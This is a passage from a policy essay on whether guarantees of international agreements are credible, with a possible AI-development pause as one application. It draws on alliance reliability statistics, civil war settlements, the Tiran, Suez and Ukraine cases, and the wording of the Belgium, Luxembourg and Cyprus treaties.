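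There is some evidence that states keep track of whether others honour their commitments. PoliSciData, a site for teaching political analysis, summarises a statistical study of alliance records in which states with a reputation for keeping their commitments were significantly more likely to join future alliances. The study treats reputation as a factor separate from immediate strategic interests. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* examines why states ally with unreliable partners at all, and argues that they hedge by spreading their alliances. This hedging suggests that states take note of a partner's record even when they still sign an alliance.

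In *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence*, Henry disputes the view that abandoning one ally damages every other American alliance. Other allies will welcome the abandonment if they fear escalation more than they fear the consequences of the abandonment. Suppose the United States has promised to defend a state that seems eager to fight a nuclear power. A neighbouring ally might be relieved to see Washington stay out, since a war could spread to its own territory.

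These findings are compatible, since states may prefer partners with good records and still judge a particular broken promise by what it means for them. Finding that reliable states get more allies does not show how much a single failure harms a state, and reliable states may have attracted allies for other reasons. An AI guarantor's other partners might likewise be glad to see it ignore a doubtful alarm, but worry if it ignored a proven breakout.

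In the decision rule, though, L is the loss the guarantor expects. A government that wrongly believes its reputation is at stake everywhere will keep promises it would otherwise break. Parties to an agreement therefore need to know what the guarantor's leaders believe about reputation, and later leaders may believe something else.

### How often allies kept their promises

Alliances provide the best statistics on whether states keep their promises when called on to act. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, reviews the main estimates of how often allies do so, which range from under a third of the time to about three quarters.

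| Estimate | Period | What counts as keeping the promise | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Joining the ally's war | 27% |
| Siverson and King | 1815–1965 | Joining the ally's war | 23% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | Doing what the treaty specified | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Doing what the treaty specified, with a minimum number of troops or deaths for joining a war | 50% (defence pacts: 41%) |
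| Chiba and colleagues | Two centuries | Several definitions compared | About two thirds |

Storm reports Sabrosky's 1980 estimate of how often allies honored their commitments in war as 27 percent in the main text and 20 percent in a footnote. Either figure would suggest that an alliance is worth little when war comes. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) argue in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* that the early counts were too low because they took too little account of what the allies had promised. Many treaties apply only to certain enemies or regions, and many do not require anyone to fight.

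The same behavior can produce very different reliability rates, depending on which alliances count as promises to fight. Suppose a hundred states have an ally at war, and 27 of them join the fighting. If every alliance counts as a promise to fight, these states kept 27 percent of their promises. But if only 36 had promised to fight in that kind of war, including all 27 that joined, the rate is 75 percent. Leeds and colleagues also count a state as reliable if it promised to stay neutral and did so.

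Reading treaties closely still leaves difficult cases. When India attacked Pakistan in 1971, the United States and Pakistan both belonged to the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, but the American commitment under its treaty covered only communist aggression. A researcher who read only that treaty would find no broken promise. Storm counts the war as a test of American reliability because a separate 1959 agreement committed the United States to defend Pakistan.

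Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) used the approach of Leeds and colleagues but extended the period to 2003, and the share of promises that allies kept fell to 50 percent. For defence pacts it was 41.18 percent. Storm counts 59 tests of alliances in their data from 1816 to 1944 and 43 from 1945 to 2003, and the rate for defence pacts matches 42 promises kept out of these 102. Storm also reports a rate of 13.95 percent, which matches 6 of the 43 later tests. That would leave 36 kept out of the earlier 59, or 61 percent, so most of the fall comes from the years after 1945.

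Part of that fall may come from the definitions. The data include only interstate wars with at least 500 battle deaths within a year. They therefore leave out the attacks of September 11, 2001, the only attacks for which NATO has activated its mutual defence clause. To count as joining a war, an ally must contribute at least 1,000 troops or suffer at least 100 battle deaths. An ally that persuades the attacker to stop by sending weapons or moving ships into the area therefore counts as having broken its promise.

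Storm traces the United States' score of zero for the whole period after 1945 to five tests. Three are the two Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s and the war of 1971. The 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador counts as the other two because the United States had promised to defend both countries. It could not have defended one without fighting the other.

Most American alliances of the period nevertheless lasted, which is surprising if reneging damages a state's reputation and the United States really reneged every time. Storm concludes that the measure misses much of what allies do for each other. But the alliances' survival would also fit Henry's argument that partners don't punish every failure.

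*What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds 2025) gives the most recent estimate. Using updated data and several sets of coding rules, it finds that states fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances invoked by war and violated about one third. It too finds lower reliability after 1945, particularly in alliances with many members, but a few closely related cases account for the lower figure in those alliances. Such clusters arise easily because one war can test several promises, and researchers count each separately. Ten allies staying out of the same war for the same reason is weaker evidence of unreliability than ten failures in ten different wars.

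In the extension of Gan's example, a guarantor that acts 74.5 percent of the time could support the pause for a little over six months. One that acts two thirds of the time would barely meet the requirement on the first day, and one that acts 50 percent of the time would fall short from the start. These comparisons may be too favourable, because the wars in the alliance data were impossible to miss, whereas a remote guarantor may have to act on disputed evidence about what a data centre contains.

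### Why wars test the weaker promises

These rates describe only promises that someone challenged. Rivals are more likely to attack when they expect the victim's allies to stay out, so they test less reliable alliances more often.

Suppose guarantors would honour a hundred strong guarantees 90 percent of the time and a hundred weak ones 30 percent of the time, for an average of 60 percent. If rivals challenge 5 of the strong guarantees and 30 of the weak ones, the guarantors will act, on average, in 13.5 of the 35 cases (4.5 strong and 9 weak). A researcher who looks only at the challenges will report a rate of about 39 percent.

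However, *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* (Johnson and Wolford, 2022) found that although less reliable alliances were worse at deterring disputes, the disputes they failed to deter were less likely to escalate. The paper studied disputes that challengers began against members of defensive alliances, and used recent shifts in military capabilities as a sign that challengers had changed their estimates of an alliance's reliability. Johnson and Wolford attribute the lower rate of escalation to states making concessions instead of risking war when they doubt their allies.

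If a threatened state with an unreliable ally gives in, no war follows and the alliance doesn't enter the war statistics. Suppose that 4 of the 5 challenges to strong guarantees lead to war, but only 12 of the 30 challenges to weak ones. The guarantors then act in an average of 7.2 of the 16 wars, or 45 percent, which is closer to the true average of 60 percent but still below it. If fewer than 4 challenges to weak guarantees led to war, the statistics would overstate the guarantors' reliability. So the war record probably understates reliability, but this depends on how often threatened states give in.

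By Storm's figures, war tested 53 percent of the defence alliances active between 1816 and 1944, but only 19 percent of those active between 1945 and 2003. Storm suggests that untested alliances may have succeeded by deterring attack, and that researchers should count this as reliability. But an alliance that nobody wanted to challenge would also go untested. Storm cites Kuo's finding that untested alliances tend to include more democracies and more trading partners, both of which are associated with less conflict anyway. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann suspect that nuclear weapons explain why major powers so rarely appear in their data.

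If deterrence explains why so many promises go untested, a state deciding whether to rely on a guarantee should expect guarantors to keep their word more often than they do in the war statistics. It should lower that estimate once a rival openly challenges the guarantee, because the challenge suggests that the rival, which has also studied the guarantor, expects it to stay out.

### Who breaks alliances

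Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, examined which states broke their alliances between 1816 and 1944. Governments give something up to form an alliance, so they should mostly sign those they intend to keep. Leeds therefore looked at whether the states that broke their promises had little to lose by doing so, or whether something had changed since they signed.

The evidence supported both explanations. States were more likely to renege if their power or their way of making policy had changed since the alliance began. Non-democratic states and major powers were also more likely to renege, which Leeds attributes to the smaller losses they suffer for doing so. In the decision rule, change can reduce V or raise K after negotiations end, while major powers start with a smaller L. This makes choosing a guarantor harder, because the states most able to punish a cheat may also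 lose the least by breaking their word.

The finding about democracies is less secure. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, from IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, attributes reliability to the geopolitical situation and opportunities to renege rather than to domestic institutions. A democracy may have a good record partly because it has had few tempting chances to break its promises. If so, choosing a democratic guarantor will not help much when its interests favor breaking the guarantee.

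The partner can also change. In *A Winning Proposition?*, Long follows Leeds in looking at what has happened since an alliance began, and explores whether a state's performance in past wars affects how likely its allies are to help it. A state that has fought badly might reasonably expect less help, because its allies would have to do more of the fighting. The equivalent for an AI agreement would be a victim that had fallen so far behind that the guarantor could no longer restore the balance without sacrificing too much.

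A government deciding whether to honour a decades-old treaty will weigh the costs as they stand today, and its view of them may have changed since the promise was made. Payne (2026), in *A Fading Western Alliance System?*, writes that many people now regard the costs and risks of America's earlier military commitments as unacceptable, especially because most allies have long relied heavily on American power and spending.

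A guarantee of a five-year AI pause, as in Gan's test case, would have to survive changes of this kind. A guarantor that could at first punish cheats by withholding chips, with little loss to itself, would lose that option if the parties learned to make their own.

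## Guarantees without troops or inspectors on the ground

A guarantor that stations people where an agreement applies changes the choice it will face after a violation. The distant guarantor in the earlier example had a stake of 2 and would have lost 3 by reneging and 9 by acting, so it stayed out. Suppose that moving forces to the region accounts for 4 of those 9. If the guarantor moves them there in advance, it will lose only 5 by acting later. This equals its stake plus the loss from reneging (2 + 3), so it now keeps its word.

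Soldiers on the ground may notice violations that satellites miss, and their government may find it harder to abandon the guarantee once some of them have died. A large enough force can also stop an attacker from winning before help arrives. A remote guarantor has to find substitutes for these advantages, or the parties have to manage without them.

### Civil wars, where both sides must disarm

Civil wars are a hard test of guarantees, because a settlement usually requires both sides to give up their separate armies. After a war between states, each army can go home and rebuild behind its own border, but a rebel movement that has handed in its weapons may not survive if the government then cheats.

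Walter studied 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. She defined a guarantee as any promise by an outside power to protect the parties while they carried out a treaty. A weak guarantee was only a promise to intervene, made publicly by the guarantor's leader or envoy during the negotiations. A moderate guarantee required the outside power to deploy at least 500 soldiers before the parties began to carry out the treaty, and a strong one required at least 10,000. A settlement counted as a success if both sides had really bargained over it, the opposition survived as a bargaining party, and the war did not resume for at least five years.

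The two sides negotiated seriously in 17 of the 41 wars.

| Guarantee | Wars with negotiations | Successful settlements | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 2 | Colombia 1958, Yemen 1970 |
| Weak | 1 | 1 | Sudan 1972 |
| Moderate | 3 | 3 | Dominican Republic 1965, Zimbabwe 1979, Nicaragua 1989 |
| Strong | 2 | 2 | Lebanon 1958, Lebanon 1976 |

If guarantees made no difference, the chance of all six guaranteed cases being among the eight successes would be about 1 in 440. Colombia and Yemen, the two successes without a guarantee, also fit the theory. The rivals there had fought with peasant bands and hired tribes, so they had no organised armies of their own to disband.

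Outsiders may, however, offer guarantees mainly where peace is already likely. To check this, Walter looked at talks in which the parties had already settled their political differences. In Uganda in 1985, they had agreed on a new army and a division of posts, and they asked four countries for peacekeepers. Britain and Canada declined, and the parties never carried out the terms. In Zimbabwe, the rebels signed only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops, some of them to the camps where rebel fighters would assemble. The rebel leader, Robert Mugabe, later called the troops' presence vital because it kept the Rhodesian army from attacking the camps. So the fighters cared about guarantees, though outsiders may still have avoided the wars with the least chance of peace.

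Walter sets three conditions for believing a guarantor. First, it must have its own interest in upholding the promise. Second, it must be willing and able to use enough force to punish whichever side cheats. Third, it must signal its resolve, by stationing a force that can deter an attack without reinforcements, by placing a smaller force where an attacker would have to hit it, or by getting approval at home for further action. A guarantor that keeps its troops out of the country can send only the last of these signals.

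### The one bare promise

Sudan is therefore the only success in the table where the outside guarantee was only a promise. Emperor Haile Selassie of neighbouring Ethiopia personally guaranteed that returning southern rebels would not suffer reprisals. But the treaty also gave the south its own regional government and tax revenue, and it split the army's southern command equally between northerners and southerners. Across the guaranteed settlements, Walter found that treaties with weaker outside guarantees tended to contain stronger protections of their own.

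Later events suggest that the peace depended mostly on the internal protections. Soldiers overthrew Haile Selassie in 1974, yet the peace lasted until 1983, when Sudan's president broke up the southern regional government and civil war returned. The emperor's promise may have helped persuade the rebels to sign, but it cannot explain the last nine years of peace.

The perfect record of guarantees also depends on what counts as a guarantee. In August 1979 the factions in Chad signed an accord under which Guinea, Benin and Congo would send a neutral force. The force did not arrive on schedule, and war resumed within months. Walter's results include no failed guarantee, so Walter must have counted Chad as a war without one. If the promised force counted as a weak guarantee, promises alone would have succeeded in one of two cases.

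Requiring a promise to be public also excludes the failed American guarantee to South Vietnam. Before the Paris peace agreement of January 1973, President Richard Nixon assured South Vietnam's president in private letters that the United States would respond with full force if North Vietnam violated the agreement. American troops went home, and that summer Congress cut off money for further combat in Indochina. North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975 without an American military response. A secret promise does little to bind a guarantor, and Congress had never approved this one.

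### Settlements that held with little force

Walter concluded that peacekeeping helps to end a civil war only if it is backed by a promise to use force, and that unarmed observers would help little. The Central American settlements fit this conclusion poorly. Nicaragua's guarantee of 1989 consisted of 260 unarmed United Nations peacekeepers and 800 armed Venezuelan paratroopers, who could hardly have beaten the Nicaraguan army. El Salvador's war ended in 1992 and Guatemala's in 1996, with United Nations missions that could verify the terms but had no mandate to impose them. Both settlements were less than five years old when Walter wrote, and both held.

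Mark Peceny and William Stanley (2001), in *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America*, argue that outsiders did not provide credible security guarantees in any of the three countries. They credit a change in the rivals' political practices, encouraged by international actors, that led former enemies to expect fair elections and fewer abuses. A defender of Walter could reply that the United States had great influence over the region and that losing its support would have been a serious punishment, though one imposed from a distance.

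Caroline Hartzell, Matthew Hoddie and Donald Rothchild (2001), in *Stabilizing the Peace After Civil War*, examined how long negotiated settlements lasted between 1945 and 1998. They found that outside enforcement, territorial autonomy, a history of stable democracy, and a war that had been long but not very intense all improved the prospects of peace. This supports guarantees, but as one influence among several. Walter's later book *Committing to Peace*, which uses data up to 1992, likewise treats effective power-sharing as crucial alongside security guarantees.

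Dwyer's *Window for Peace* (2017) distinguishes guarantees that offer verification, operational support or enforcement. Virginia Page Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) compared civil war ceasefires with and without peacekeepers. She found that peace lasted longer with them, even though they tended to go to the more difficult cases, and that missions operating with the parties' consent worked about as well as those with a mandate to use force. Even peacekeepers who could not win a battle can reassure each side about small incidents and make a large attack more politically damaging to the attacker.

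So people on the ground may matter even when they cannot fight. These studies provide little evidence about guarantors who send nobody, because in almost every success that involved outside help, outsiders were also present.

### Weapons and soldiers stationed abroad

Alliances between states offer a better comparison, since some allies station forces on a partner's territory and others only sign a treaty. *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014) compared nuclear powers' use of the two methods, using a new dataset of nuclear weapons deployed abroad from 1950 to 2000. A public defence pact ties the guarantor's hands, while moving weapons to the partner's territory sinks costs. A formal alliance with a nuclear power seemed to protect states considerably from attack, and stationing nuclear weapons on their soil had no detectable additional effect. In a London School of Economics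 blog post, Fuhrmann (2014) concluded that an offshore nuclear deterrent would be just as effective as sending bombs abroad.

This is good evidence for remote guarantees, but nuclear guarantees are unusual. A nuclear missile can reach its target from the guarantor's own territory or from a submarine, so moving weapons closer adds little to what the guarantor can do. Nuclear powers may also have sent weapons to the partners in most danger, which would make the deployments look less useful than they were. Finally, attacks on allies are easy to see, so the study doesn't show whether a pact would deter secret cheating.

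Soldiers might deter an attack in a way that weapons don't, because the soldiers' deaths could bring their country into the war. A tripwire force is a small force, too weak to win, that a government stations abroad for this reason. *The Truth About Tripwires* (Dan Reiter and Paul Poast, 2021) argues that such forces are unlikely to deter. A government can lose a few soldiers without going to war over them. The force is also too small to change the local balance, so an attacker may hope to seize what it wants before reinforcements arrive. The guarantor would then have to decide whether to start a much larger war to reverse the seizure.

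A small presence can fail to deter an attack, or be withdrawn after taking casualties. The United States withdrew its combat troops from South Korea in 1949 but left about 500 military advisers. North Korea invaded in June 1950 and took Seoul in three days. The United States did then fight, but the advisers' presence had not convinced North Korea that it would. In Rwanda in April 1994, soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium withdrew the rest of its contingent, and the United Nations Security Council cut the mission from about 2,500 troops to 270 as the genocide spread.

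In *The Tripwire Effect*, Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward (2023) used survey experiments to test how the American public would react to hypothetical attacks abroad, some of which killed American troops. They found only weak support for the idea that such deaths create an overwhelming public demand for war. People may react differently to a real attack, with funerals and presidential speeches, and leaders may intervene without public pressure. But a state that relies on a tripwire should not assume that the guarantor's voters will force their government to act.

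Reiter and Poast think that large deployments, by contrast, can deter by making a quick victory impossible. It is also hard to tell when a small force has deterred an attack. The Soviet Union never attacked the Western garrison in Berlin during the Cold War, even though the garrison could not have held the city. But the garrison had large armies and nuclear weapons behind it, so we can't tell how much of the deterrence came from the garrison itself.

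### The Straits of Tiran, 1957 to 1967

In October 1956 Israel invaded Egypt's Sinai peninsula and captured Sharm el-Sheikh, which overlooks the Straits of Tiran. Egypt had used this position to keep ships from reaching the Israeli port of Eilat. President Dwight Eisenhower wanted Israel to withdraw, and Israel wanted to know that the straits would stay open if it did.

On 11 February 1957, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles gave the Israeli ambassador, Abba Eban, a written memorandum. In it, the United States described the Gulf of Aqaba as international waters and said it was prepared to use the right of passage for its own ships and to join other countries in securing general recognition of that right. It did not promise to fight for Israeli ships. In March, Israel declared that it would treat armed interference with its ships as an attack justifying self-defence, and then withdrew from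 Sharm el-Sheikh, where United Nations troops took over with Egypt's consent.

The straits stayed open for ten years. On 18 May 1967 Egypt asked the United Nations to remove its troops, and Secretary-General U Thant agreed. Four days later President Gamal Abdel Nasser announced that the straits were closed to Israeli ships.

Nobody had to detect the violation, because Egypt announced it. President Lyndon Johnson called the blockade illegal the next day, but he did not send warships through it. His government worked with Britain on a declaration by seafaring nations, to be followed if necessary by an international naval escort. Few governments would provide ships. Congress was wary too, with hundreds of thousands of American troops already in Vietnam. On 26 May Johnson told Eban that Israel would not be alone unless it decided to go alone.

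Israel could not wait indefinitely, because calling up its reserves had taken workers out of the economy and Egypt was building up its forces in Sinai. Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt on 30 May. On 5 June, two weeks after Nasser's announcement, Israel attacked Egypt.

The United States had promised to join with others and was trying to find partners, so it is too simple to say that it broke its word. But the downsides of acting had grown since 1957, and the memorandum did not specify which force would sail or by what date. The United States was still preparing its response when, in the Israeli government's view, the time for one ran out.

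United Nations troops were stationed at the straits throughout the ten quiet years, so those years do not prove that the American assurance worked by itself. The troops' weakness was that Egypt could ask them to leave, but their departure did give Israel a few days' warning, which a purely remote guarantee would not have provided. Inspectors who depend on the consent of the party they inspect can likewise provide a warning if that party expels them, as long as someone is ready to respond.

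### The Suez ceasefire of August 1970

Egypt lost Sinai in the 1967 war, and the Suez Canal became the front line. By the summer of 1970, Soviet crews were operating some of the anti-aircraft missiles that defended Egypt against Israeli air raids. Secretary of State William Rogers arranged a 90-day ceasefire, which began on the night of 7 August.

The agreement also froze military positions within 50 kilometres of the canal on each side. Neither side could bring in or build new military installations there, though they could maintain existing ones. Each side would check the other by its own means, without inspectors, and could fly reconnaissance aircraft on its own side up to 10 kilometres from the canal. The United States also watched, with U-2 spy planes flying from Cyprus.

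Within days Israel accused Egypt of moving missiles into the zone. American analysts could see missiles near the canal, but the U-2 flights had begun only after the ceasefire took effect, so they had no adequate pictures from the moment it began. Suppose a photograph taken on the third day of the ceasefire shows 12 missile batteries in an area, and the last reliable picture, from a week earlier, shows 7. Egypt could have brought in anywhere from none to all 5 of the additional batteries after the ceasefire began, and a sharper photograph on the third day would not narrow that range.

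On 19 August the State Department said that Egypt had moved missiles forward around the time the ceasefire began, but that the evidence of movement after the deadline was inconclusive. Later flights made such movement easier to detect because they could show changes from one mission to the next. In early September, nearly four weeks into the ceasefire, the United States concluded that violations had occurred.

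By then the missiles were in place, and removing them by force would have restarted the war that the agreement had stopped. The United States protested to Egypt and the Soviet Union but did not get the missiles withdrawn. Instead, it compensated Israel for the violation with more aircraft and military credits. Israel suspended its part in the peace talks in September and returned at the end of December.

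The shooting did not resume when the 90 days ran out, so remote monitoring was good enough for the ceasefire, which everyone could observe and both sides wanted to keep. The freeze on missiles failed, and in October 1973 Egypt's army crossed the canal under the protection of air defences that included missiles near the front. If the parties had agreed on an inventory of batteries before the deadline, with photographs that both accepted, Washington could have judged the first violations within days, though it would still have had to decide how to respond.

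### Ukraine in 2025 and 2026

The guarantees under discussion for Ukraine combine remote monitoring, a promise from a distant power, and foreign troops. Ukraine has reason to care about the details because it had received written assurances in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994 and had seen observers fail after Russia's first invasion in 2014. As The Irish Times' *Ukraine agrees western military response for enforcing any ceasefire with Russia* (2026) recounts, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe could observe violations of the Minsk ceasefires of 2014 and 2015 but had no mandate to enforce the ceasefires, and they repeatedly collapsed.

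Ukraine's partners therefore discussed an explicit schedule of responses in December 2025 and January 2026. According to people briefed on the talks, a Russian violation would bring a diplomatic warning within 24 hours, along with any necessary action by the Ukrainian army. If the fighting continued, forces from the Coalition of the Willing, a group of mostly European states, would step in. If it grew into a larger attack, a Western-backed force that included the American military would respond 72 hours after the first breach.

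A fixed schedule makes a delay like the one in 1967 easier to recognise as a broken promise. But if every pause in the fighting reset the clock, Russia could attack for two days, stop for one and begin again without ever reaching the third stage. The parties could prevent this by counting violations over a longer period, so that several short attacks had the same consequences as one long one.

At a meeting in Paris on 6 January, 35 countries agreed on a framework for Ukraine. Anews' *Washington, European allies agree to set up joint mechanism for Ukraine* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron of France said the United States would lead the monitoring of a ceasefire. Britain and France would set up military hubs in Ukraine after a ceasefire. Ukraine would keep an army of about 800,000, so it would avoid the main danger in the civil wars Walter studied. The Independent's *What to know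 about Ukraine allies’ security guarantees* adds that the size and financing of the foreign force remained undisclosed, and that many countries' parliaments would have to approve deployments.

*Die Welt* put the initial force at 10,000 to 15,000 troops for the first six months, according to Tiền Phong's *Châu Âu có thể triển khai 15.000 binh sĩ đến Ukraine*. That would count as a strong guarantee under Walter's coding, but her second condition requires that the force be able to punish the violator. Spread along a 1,400-kilometre front line, it would have 7 to 11 soldiers per kilometre, so it would mainly have to serve as a tripwire and help the Ukrainian army. UNITED24 Media's *European Peacekeepers Could Return Fire Against Russian Forces in Ukraine After Ceasefire* describes a force outside NATO that could defend itself against Russian drones and other attacks, but this leaves open whether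 it would fight if Russia attacked only Ukrainians.

The American part would be remote. Zadorozhnyy (2026) reported in November, in *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees*, that American negotiators had privately excluded troops and bases. They were offering an arrangement modelled on Article 5, NATO's mutual defence clause, but had not settled who would respond to an attack or whether anyone would have to use force. President Volodymyr Zelensky told allies that he did not understand what the commitments would mean without troops or bases. He wanted the commitments written down immediately and in force for decades, while an American official said that they belonged in the final peace deal.

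American aircraft could still join a response from outside Ukraine, so the refusal of bases does not rule out the third stage of the January plan. But it removes one way for Washington to show that it meant to carry out the plan.

### Who controls the sensors

Monitoring the front from a distance looks more feasible than it did at Suez. NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026) describes a band 10 to 20 miles wide on either side of the line in which drones with thermal cameras detect almost any movement. Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, says neither army can gather a large ground force there without being seen. But these drones belong to the armies, and a ceasefire might ground many of them. Detecting missiles launched from deep inside Russia would also require other sensors, such as satellites.

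Even good sensors do not show who broke a ceasefire first. During the US-mediated truce of 9 to 11 May 2026, Russia and Ukraine both reported fighting along the front (Pruchnicka and Papachristou, 2026, *Ukraine and Russia fight on despite US-mediated ceasefire*). A guarantor that must respond within 24 hours needs a rule in advance for cases where it is unclear who broke the ceasefire first.

The sensors' owner can also turn them off. In October, Ukraine's military lost part of its access to Starshield, an American government satellite network it used for drone navigation and air defence. Ukrainian sources quoted in ABC News' *Ukraine faces loss of key US-affiliated satellite support* said the restriction had disrupted critical missions and that American warnings of Russian strikes had come late. President Donald Trump said intelligence sharing was continuing as usual. He was pressing Ukraine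 at the time to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. Lastovyria (2026), in *Why this U.S. intel cutoff was different*, wrote that no official report had confirmed a cutoff, but that missiles had hit before the alarms sounded and that Europe had no substitute.

This matters for a ceasefire because the United States would both lead the monitoring and help decide the response. Suppose that American sensors detect nine in ten violations, that Washington shares seven in ten of those findings, and that the European force acts on four in five of the violations it can prove. Russia would face a European response to about half of its violations. If the Europeans also had their own sensors, which did not depend on Washington's willingness to share, and these caught six in ten of the violations that Washington detected but did not disclose, the figure would rise to about 63 percent.

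After meeting in Berlin on 19 November, the leaders of Germany, France, Britain and Ukraine called for legally binding guarantees once a ceasefire begins. Their *Joint Statement* (2026), published by the German federal government, says the guarantees could include American-led monitoring, a European-led force with American support, and a binding commitment to take measures to restore peace if Russia attacks again. That commitment would be subject to national procedures, so the advance approval that Walter lists as a signal of resolve is still missing. The coalition's troops had been rehearsing, mostly in Poland.

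On 30 November or shortly before, Zelensky met General Alexus Grynkewich, the commander of American forces in Europe, in Kyiv. He said afterwards that the American and European sides had jointly confirmed specific options and concrete provisions, according to Basmat's *Security guarantees 'taking on more concrete form,' Zelensky says* (1 December 2026). There was still no general ceasefire for them to guarantee. Ukraine was ready to stop at the existing front line, but Moscow was making territorial demands and opposed European forces in Ukraine, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Is Ready for a Front-Line Ceasefire. What Stands in the Way?* (2026). Russia may accept only a remote guarantee, which gives Ukraine reason to doubt that such a guarantee would restrain Russia.

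### What can replace presence

A distant guarantor can identify violations without observers on the ground if the violations are large and happen in the open, and if the parties record the starting position before the agreement takes effect. It can show resolve by signing a public treaty and getting its parliament's approval in advance. It can also make acting easier and faster by storing equipment nearby or preparing sanctions that need only a signature. All of these would have helped in 1967 or 1970, and none required American soldiers at the straits or the canal.

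A guarantor abroad cannot see what happens in a closed building or protect a party that would lose everything in the first few days. Zimbabwe's rebels needed foreign soldiers beside their camps because they had gathered where the Rhodesian army could find them. Southern Sudan's former rebels kept a share of the army, so they could accept a promise from abroad. A remote guarantee is therefore most useful when the agreement leaves each party strong enough to hold out until help arrives. An agreement that requires a party to give up its last defence needs outside personnel present when the party does so.

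## How the wording of a guarantee decides whether it works

The American memorandum of 1957 on the Straits of Tiran let Washington choose when and how to act. A drafter can narrow that freedom by specifying what counts as a violation, who decides, whether the guarantor must act or only may, whether several guarantors are responsible jointly or individually, and when the promise begins and ends.

The guarantees in four treaties differed in their wording. Five great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839, and a similar group guaranteed Luxembourg's in 1867. In 1919 Britain and the United States promised to defend France against Germany. Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the independence and constitution of Cyprus in 1960.

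| | Belgium 1839 | Luxembourg 1867 | France 1919 | Cyprus 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Breach of the settlement, including Belgium's neutrality | Breach of neutrality | Unprovoked German aggression | Breach of the treaty, such as union with another state |
| **Who decides** | No rule | No rule | No rule | The guarantors consult, then each decides |
| **Duty or right** | A guarantee, with no action specified | A guarantee, with no action specified | Duty to help at once | Duty to consult, right to act |
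| **Together or alone** | No rule | "Collective" | Two treaties, one dependent on the other | Together if possible, otherwise alone |
| **End** | None | None | When the League of Nations could protect France | None |

### What counts as a violation

Germany's violation of Belgian neutrality in 1914 was easy to recognise. Germany demanded passage for its army on 2 August and crossed the border on 4 August, and Britain declared war that night. But the treaty did not say how large a violation had to be or what a guarantor had to do about it. The British cabinet decided that a "substantial violation" would oblige it to act, so it could have overlooked a march through one corner of the country.

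Days earlier, ministers had told the king that Belgium would be a question of policy more than legal obligation. William Gladstone had set a precedent as prime minister in 1870, when he made temporary treaties to protect Belgium. In a speech reproduced by The Lonsdale Battalion, a local history website, he denied that a guarantee binds every party whatever its position when the occasion arises. Britain also had a strong interest in keeping a hostile power off the Belgian coast. It therefore honoured the guarantee in 1914, but the guarantee had not deterred Germany, which occupied most of Belgium for four years.

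A condition that depends on motive leaves more room for argument. Under the Triple Alliance of 1882, Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy promised to help one another against unprovoked attack. Benson (2011), in *Unpacking Alliances*, points out that a member could stay out without breaking such a treaty if it thought its ally had provoked the war. Italy did so in 1914. In contrast, the British promise to Poland in August 1939 let Poland decide when it applied, because it covered any German threat to Polish independence that Poland considered vital to resist by force.

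### A right to act: Cyprus

Article IV of the Cyprus treaty required the guarantors to consult one another after a breach. If they could not act together, each reserved the right to act alone, with the "sole aim" of restoring what the treaty had created.

On 15 July 1974, Greece's military government organised a coup in Cyprus that installed a supporter of union with Greece. The treaty prohibited such a union, so one of the guarantors had helped to cause the breach. Britain had troops at its bases on the island but declined Turkey's request for joint action. Turkey invaded on 20 July, citing Article IV. Within days the coup government and the Greek military government both fell, but Turkey launched a second offensive in August and eventually occupied about 36 percent of the island.

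Most legal scholars consider the invasion illegal. Article IV does not mention force, and several lawyers argue that the United Nations Charter would have overridden any mention of it. Turkey's case is stronger for July, when the coup had just overturned the constitution, than for August. But nobody was responsible for judging whether Turkey was still pursuing the permitted aim.

If a guarantee gives a right to act rather than a duty, a reluctant guarantor can stay out of a war, but the guarantor with the strongest interest of its own can also go in alone. The parties therefore have to consider a guarantor's aims as well as whether its stake is large enough. The drafters in 1960 could have required outside approval for any use of force, and withdrawal by a fixed date once constitutional government returned. Neither requirement would have stopped a determined army, but it is much easier to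 tell that an army has stayed past a fixed date than that it acted with the wrong aim.

### Together or each alone: Luxembourg

If three friends are jointly and severally liable for a debt of 900 dollars, the lender can demand all of it from any one of them. A guarantee between states can work the same way, so that each guarantor has to act even if the others refuse. According to the British government, Britain's promise to Luxembourg was much weaker.

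In 1867 France tried to buy Luxembourg from the Dutch king, and Prussia, which had a garrison there, objected. Prussia agreed to withdraw if the European powers guaranteed the duchy's neutrality. The British foreign secretary, Lord Stanley, proposed only that the powers promise to respect that neutrality, but at Prussia's request the treaty of 11 May placed it under the powers' "collective guarantee".

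Two days later the prime minister, Lord Derby, told the House of Lords that Britain had no separate duty to enforce the treaty (*Duchy of Luxemburg the Conference*, in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates). In June he added that if France or Prussia violated Luxembourg's neutrality, the other guarantors would have no obligation, because the violator was itself a guarantor. According to Hansard, he called these the only two powers likely to do it. Stanley compared the arrangement to "limited liability". He said in a speech recorded in Hansard that the guarantee gave Britain a right to make war but did not necessarily oblige it to.

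Lord Houghton objected that this made the promise useless. He quoted an Oxford professor of international law, who had observed that no one could then call for help except when help was impossible. Lord Russell reported that people in Prussia were saying there was no use signing treaties with England. The Spectator complained that ministers wanted credit for preventing a war without taking on any new obligation.

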